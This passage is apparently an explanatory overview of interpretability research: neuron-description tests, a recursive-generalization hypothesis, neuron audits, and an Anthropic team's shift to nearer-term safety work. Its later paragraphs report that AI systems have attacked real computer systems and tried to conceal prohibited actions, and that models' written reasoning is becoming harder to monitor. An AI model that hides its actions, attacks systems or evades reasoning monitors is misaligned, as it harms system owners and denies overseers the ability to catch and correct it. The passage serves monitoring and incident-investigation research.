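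- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The substitution test is the most demanding, because a vague description would give poor values. A test that only requires telling a neuron's passages from random text is much easier to pass. A neuron for Colorado would pass with the description "American places", since random text rarely mentions American places.

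In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of the early evidence. He proposes that neurons grow by "recursive generalization". In one of his examples, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the meanings were unrelated. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis.

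Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B give him some support. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay as saying that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. thezvi considers the work important but partly overstated, and warns against comparing the 90 per cent with an earlier figure of 1.7 per cent as if both measured the same thing. The prediction tests matter more than the audit because a flexible enough description can make almost any set of texts look like one concept.

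testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, though the post expects at least some of the work to transfer.

Describing neurons doesn't by itself explain a behaviour. In a model with Chinchilla's 2.6 million neurons, the strongest 7.8 per cent would still be about 200,000 at every token, and researchers would have to work out which of them matter for a given answer and how they combine. But if the descriptions prove accurate, a circuit of neurons would already be labelled and would have no error nodes. Circuit-finding methods would still have the same problems with saturation and redundancy.

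### Anthropic's move to nearer-term work

Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to decompose models completely. Lindsey, one of the lead researchers on attribution graphs, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team's main aim had been to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact to produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

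One of his reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, someone has to inspect the activations directly.

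Another reason is to investigate real incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal prohibited actions. To explain such an incident, researchers often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, or which part of its context led it to act. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, and the team continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

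These reasons concern urgency and are compatible with Goodfire's findings, since full decomposition could be possible but come too late for the incidents Anthropic has to investigate now. Lindsey also describes new research that characterises models at other levels of abstraction and need not start from individual components.

An investigation of one incident can succeed without a complete circuit. In the multiple-choice study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers identified one refusal feature, weakened it and recovered most of the right answers, while the rest of the computation remained unexplained. Monitoring is harder because it means detecting problems that nobody has described in advance, which could occur in an unlabelled error node or an overlooked backup head.
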